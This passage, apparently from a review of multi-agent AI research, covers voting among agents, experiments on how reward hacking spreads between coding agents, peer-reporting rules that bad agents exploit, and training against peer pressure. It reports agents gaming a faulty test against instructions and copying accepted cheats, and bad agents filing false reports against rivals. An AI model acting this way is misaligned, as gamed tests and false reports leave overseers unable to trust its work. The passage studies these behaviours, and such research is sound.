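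However, each copy of GPT-5.6 Sol got all of these maths problems right before the discussion, so the method protected the team from its bad members but didn't make it better than one good member. With seven agents and six rounds, it also takes 91 calls to a language model per question. An agent that wrongly trusts its own answer may discard the correct ones, so the method works only if the agents can judge answers reasonably well.

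In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with agents that read hazard warnings from web pages about chemicals. The best of three models made no errors in 90 attempts, the middle one failed in 7 of 87 and the worst in 30 of 90. A majority vote failed in 1 of 90. Voting protected against the worst model but did not clearly improve on the best. The test covered only nine chemicals, and the program that counts the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if this program failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

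### How cheating spreads

Voting works best when errors are independent, but agents that read one another's work may start making the same ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether they copy cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty visible test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

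When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The 94% wrote their own versions of the cheat instead of copying the code word for word.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but results varied a lot between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model much more likely to copy cheats than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

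Catching cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

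Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It rose to only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

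The planted cheater was 0.4% of each network, a far smaller share than in any of the MARL experiments. But it may not have caused all of the cheating. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours did, and in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test led 14% of agents to cheat. All 12 networks had a planted cheater, so there was no control network. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating also depends heavily on the task.

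Cheating differs from random error because it follows a method that other agents can recognise and repeat. In these experiments, it was also the only way to pass the test. Random wrong code gives teammates nothing worth copying, so we can't infer from the 94% figure how far random mistakes would spread. An experimenter could test this by putting random wrong code in the same record and counting how many agents repeat its errors.

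Random errors can still spread when one agent builds on another's work, as they did in the linear coding teams, but they don't make the next agent more likely to break rules on its own. The two problems also need different remedies, because more links between agents help them correct random mistakes, but each link can expose an agent to a cheat.

### Penalties that bad agents can exploit

A team could try to remove members that misbehave. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulations where agents competed: marketing products on social media, running chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. In each, agents could report one another for breaking rules of conduct, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Half of the agents were bad. The researchers produced them in one version by training a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad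 medical advice or insecure code, and in others by prompting agents to win at any cost.

The simplest rule removed any agent that another agent reported. Bad agents filed false reports to remove competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations with specially trained agents, the rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones, although nobody had trained the bad agents to abuse the reports.

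Ye and Steinhardt then compared this rule with four others. In the table, a score of 1 means that the rule does no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. All the figures come from the specially trained agents:

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any agent that is reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
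| Check, and remove agents that file false reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Track each agent's reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Track reliability, with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against some prompted agents but did worse than chance in this chatbot simulation. This method treats an honest mistake the same as deliberate abuse, much as strict tit-for-tat retaliates even when a defection was accidental.

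The last two rules give less weight to reports from agents that have been wrong before. In the simpler version, an agent's reliability is:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that a checking program upheld, and f is the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 0.67. One false report lowers this to 0.5, and two accurate reports restore it, so an agent can keep filing false reports as long as it mixes in enough accurate ones.

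The stricter version replaces f with a penalty that grows with each false report. If the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, an agent needs six accurate reports to make up for one false report and 18 to make up for two. This rule ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

This way of scoring reliability might be too strict for a team that works together for a long time. Suppose an honest agent is wrong in 5% of its reports. Its reliability score is still 0.68 after 100 reports but falls to 0.20 after 1,000, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so they could hardly have revealed this problem. A designer could avoid it by no longer counting old mistakes.

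These bad agents were numerous and mostly pursued their own advantage, so the experiment provides little evidence about a few erratic ones. Tracking reliability should work for erratic agents too, since it depends on how often an agent is wrong, whatever the reason.

### Training among unreliable peers

None of these studies trained a whole team of language-model agents with a few erratic members. Zhou and colleagues came close, though they left the agents' models unchanged. They ran each team on practice questions and collected cases in which teammates had misled or corrected an agent. Another language model then used these cases to rewrite each agent's prompt. One of the resulting prompts told the agent to use its teammates' valid insights but be wary of misleading information. The teams were less resilient without the rewritten prompts.

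Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, did train the models themselves, one at a time, in a quiz with simulated peers. The model saw each peer's answers to earlier questions and its answer to the current one. For the current question, the researchers chose at random whether each peer would agree with the model, give a tempting alternative or give an easily dismissed one. As a result, a peer's answer was right about a third of the time, and its record did not help predict its current answer.

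Reinforcement learning in this setting, with a reward for correct answers, gave the best overall accuracy of the methods tested. But it also made the models less robust to their peers' influence than before training. Song and colleagues measure robustness as the percentage change in accuracy when the peers are present. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75% when it works alone, and from 58% to 70% among peers. The model is now more accurate in both situations but loses 7% of its accuracy among peers instead of 3%. Training among unreliable peers can therefore be worthwhile even if they still influence the model too much.

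Other studies train models for related problems. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to tell reliable peers from misleading ones, and *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) aims to train agents to use good suggestions and discard bad ones. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) trains a team alongside saboteurs that keep inventing new prompts to make it behave unsafely. The Google study that got learners to cooperate by mixing in random strategies used small networks, not language models.
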